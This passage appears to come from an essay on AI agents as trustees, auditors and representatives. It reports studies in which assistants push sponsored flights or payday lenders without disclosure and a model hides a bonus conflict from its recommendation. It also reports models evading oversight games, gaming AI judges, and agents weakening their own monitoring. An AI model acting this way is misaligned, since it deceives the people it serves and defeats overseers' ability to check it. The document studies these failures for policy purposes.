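A competent agent can also work partly for someone else. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The site's standing instructions, which a customer would not normally see, encouraged the assistant to favour certain airlines but did not require it. The assistant had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at little more than half the price.

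Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. When a customer had already chosen another airline, every model sometimes brought up the sponsored flight. In those cases, the models failed to say that it was sponsored about 65% of the time on average. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights, so a customer who checked the flight details would have found no errors.

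A booking site's assistant is arguably the site's agent rather than the customer's, but the two would be easy to confuse. Changing the instructions helped with many models, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when instructed to serve only the customer.

Customers can sometimes protect themselves. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with twelve models and had the customer first ask for a neutral comparison table. Across the ten open-weight models, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0%.

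But the request works because flights are easy to compare, and someone has to think to make it. In another test, the models were instructed to promote payday lenders, which make small loans at very high interest, and the user was in financial distress. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted the lenders in all 200 trials, and the other ten models did so in 96%. Maier and colleagues do not think price comparison would solve this problem.

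An agent may favour its boss even without being told to. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight models whether a fictional company should cut spending on projects such as research. The cuts would help the company reach an income target that would earn its chief executive a $250,000 bonus. Some models were told that they reported to the chief executive, others to the board or an outside auditor. All were told to be objective.

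Models reporting to the chief executive recommended cutting 8.1 percentage points more of the budget when the company was just short of the target than when it was just above. For models reporting to the auditor, the difference was 4.3 points. The gap between these figures is small and could be due to chance, and three of the eight models showed no significant effect. A follow-up gives stronger evidence, with a difference of 12.2 points when the bonus would go to the model's supervisor and 4.2 when it would go to another executive.

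In one trial, the model calculated in its written reasoning that ending the research would earn the chief executive the bonus, and added that the bonus should not be the main reason. Its recommendation gave other reasons for ending the research and did not mention the bonus. A board that read only the recommendation would have missed the conflict of interest.

These results matter to anyone who hopes a fund manager's own AI auditor will protect the fund's members. Fiduciary duties like those Boine and Marks propose would forbid much of this behaviour, but someone would still have to detect it.

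### How well a weaker system can watch a stronger one

People might use an AI system they trust to watch a more capable one that they do not. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often this would work, using Elo ratings, which chess players use to turn a difference in skill into a chance of winning. If the overseer's rating is *G* and its opponent's is *H*, the overseer wins with probability

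1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

Equal players each win half the time. An overseer who is 400 points behind wins about 9% of games, and one who is 800 points behind wins about 1%.

Engels and colleagues had models play four games in which one side tries to deceive or escape and the other tries to stop it. They rated each model separately in the two roles and compared those ratings with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They needed the comparison because a model rated 400 points higher in general may be only slightly better at hiding something.

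| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success when the other system is 400 points stronger in general |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two AI debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help to identify a secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a harmful change hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

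Debate looks by far the best, but a judge would be right half the time just by guessing. The estimates also assume that people choose the best number of steps for closing the gap. A trusted model might check a slightly stronger one, which would then check a stronger one, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so if each of four steps worked 80% of the time, the whole chain would work only 41% of the time.

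People would also have to repeat the process as new systems arrived. If each new generation had a 10% chance of escaping oversight permanently, the chance that people were still in control would fall below half with the seventh generation.

In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better overseers but not noticeably better at beating overseers. More capable models were also better at planting working backdoors, but those backdoors were no harder to find. People may therefore be able to choose forms of oversight that favour the overseer. However, the games were simple, and the models were playing roles the researchers had assigned. A system actually trying to escape might behave differently.

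Developers also use AI judges to train other systems, and this can teach a system to fool the judge. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) explains that a judge that sees only an answer scores how plausible it is, so training can make answers more convincing without making them more correct. One remedy is to have another AI system criticise each answer before the judge decides. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that this reduced the problem, but that in one experiment the critic learned to mislead a weaker judge with spurious objections.

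Outside the laboratory, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its agents had at times weakened the monitoring placed on them.

### Why consent may not mean much

If AI overseers are unreliable, people could insist on approving important decisions themselves. Trust law already lets informed beneficiaries approve a trustee's self-dealing. But consent protects people only if they would refuse a bad deal, and a persuasive agent can make them less likely to refuse.

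*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. People may be more careful about signing away a house than about giving to charity, because more money is at stake. Still, the canvassers persuade people for a living, and most people who depended on an AI system would have far less practice at resisting persuasion.

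Suppose, for illustration, that half of an agent's proposals are good for the beneficiary, who approves 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. Three quarters of the approved proposals are then good. If a more persuasive agent gets 85% of its bad proposals approved, only 51% of the approved ones are good, which is barely more than the half that were good to begin with. A court could then infer almost nothing from approval about whether the beneficiary was well served.

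People also trust agents for poor reasons. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews studies in which users took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced programmers assumed an agent would do what its plan described. Users also preferred and trusted models that flattered them. If people choose their own representatives, they may choose ones that agree with them.

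Persuasion can also protect people. A loyal representative as persuasive as the seller's agent could talk its client out of a bad deal, perhaps better than a worried daughter or a bank clerk could. But the client would then be hearing from two equally persuasive agents and would need some reason to believe the loyal one.

### Cheap, tireless and all alike

Human guardians and auditors are scarce, and even Minnesota does not fully audit every small account. If software cut the cost of an average audit from about $800 to $8, an audit would use up less than 0.2% of even a $5,000 account. Courts could then check every account every year without waiting for a complaint.

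An AI representative is also easier to inspect than a person. A court could keep a record of every instruction the system received and every payment it made. In the trial with the chief executive's bonus, anyone who read the model's reasoning would have seen the calculation that its recommendation left out. However, a model's written reasoning may not always show why it acted.

Cheap audits can fail without anyone noticing. When Maier and colleagues first tried to repeat the flight experiment, the AI judge used up its allotted text on reasoning and returned no answer. Their software recorded those cases as unclear, so the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, when the original study suggested about 65%. They found the error because they had a published figure to compare with. An auditor of wards' accounts would have no such figure, but could plant fake thefts and check whether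 the software found them.

A representative that passes its tests may later change. Maier and colleagues found that GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight 45% of the time, while the earlier study's results implied about 71%. They think the rates most likely differ because OpenAI had changed the model it offered under that name. This change helped customers, but another might not, so a court would have to retest a representative after every update.

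The greatest danger may be that copies of one model fail together. Suppose 1,000 wards have 1,000 different guardians, each with an independent 1% chance of being a thief. About ten wards will probably lose their money. If copies of one model look after all 1,000 wards, and the model has a 1% chance of a flaw that would lose their money, the average loss is the same, but either every ward loses their money or none does. A society could recover more easily from ten such losses than from a thousand at once.

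Copies of the same model are also poor at checking each other. If two independent auditors each miss 10% of thefts, only 1% of thefts will get past both. If the auditors are copies of the same model, nearly 10% might get past both, because the copies would tend to miss the same thefts.

Using models from different companies would help, but perhaps less than people expect. In Magentic Marketplace, models from several developers all favoured the first offer. All twelve models that Maier and colleagues tested promoted payday lenders in at least 79% of trials. Developers train their models on similar data with similar methods, so the models may share weaknesses that nobody has thought to test for.

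### What an independent representative would need

The supplier of an AI representative should have no stake in the decisions the representative checks. In the flight experiments, a few words from the booking site changed the advice, and developers generally train models to put such standing instructions ahead of the user's requests. A pension fund that supplied its members with AI representatives could write the representatives' standing instructions. The supplier would also need income that the fund could not cut off. People with no wages might be unable to pay, and if the government paid, it might prefer representatives that did not question it.

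A representative needs to be capable as well as independent. In the version of Anthropic's market that counted, everyone had the same model, so nobody was at a disadvantage. A public service could aim for this by giving people a representative as capable as the one their fund manager used. The service would have to keep upgrading the representative, and people could not rely on their sense of fairness to notice when it had fallen behind.

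A loyal and capable representative would still need records that the other side had not prepared, such as statements directly from the bank. It should also be able to see the other agent's standing instructions, because those instructions contained the sponsorship in the flight experiments.

An AI system representing a person against other AI systems would need to know whom to hold responsible. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself and hires other companies' AI agents to improve an internet connection. Months later, the FBI arrives because one of these systems has used a defence contractor's network, and nobody can work out which system authorised it.

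Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company that AI systems would run and people would own. It could hold property and be sued, so it would have assets to lose. Its actions would have legal effect only if they carried its digital certificate, so a court could trace each action to the company and its owners. But the certificate would not show whether the company was loyal to the people it represented.

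Standing to sue is harder to obtain than information. The Supreme Court ruled that two retirees, James Thole and Sherry Smith, could not sue because their own pensions had not fallen, and even the best AI auditor could not have helped them. A legislature could let representatives sue on behalf of everyone in a pension fund, including people not yet born. The law would also have to stop the fund from buying off a representative with a settlement that helped only the representative's supplier.

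Finally, a court has to act on what the representative finds. Minnesota's courts seldom questioned guardians whose reports were months late, although the law required it and the delays were easy to see. AI representatives could send such courts thousands more complaints, and the courts might need AI systems of their own to keep up. People would then have to make sure the judge's system and the trustee's were not copies of the same model.
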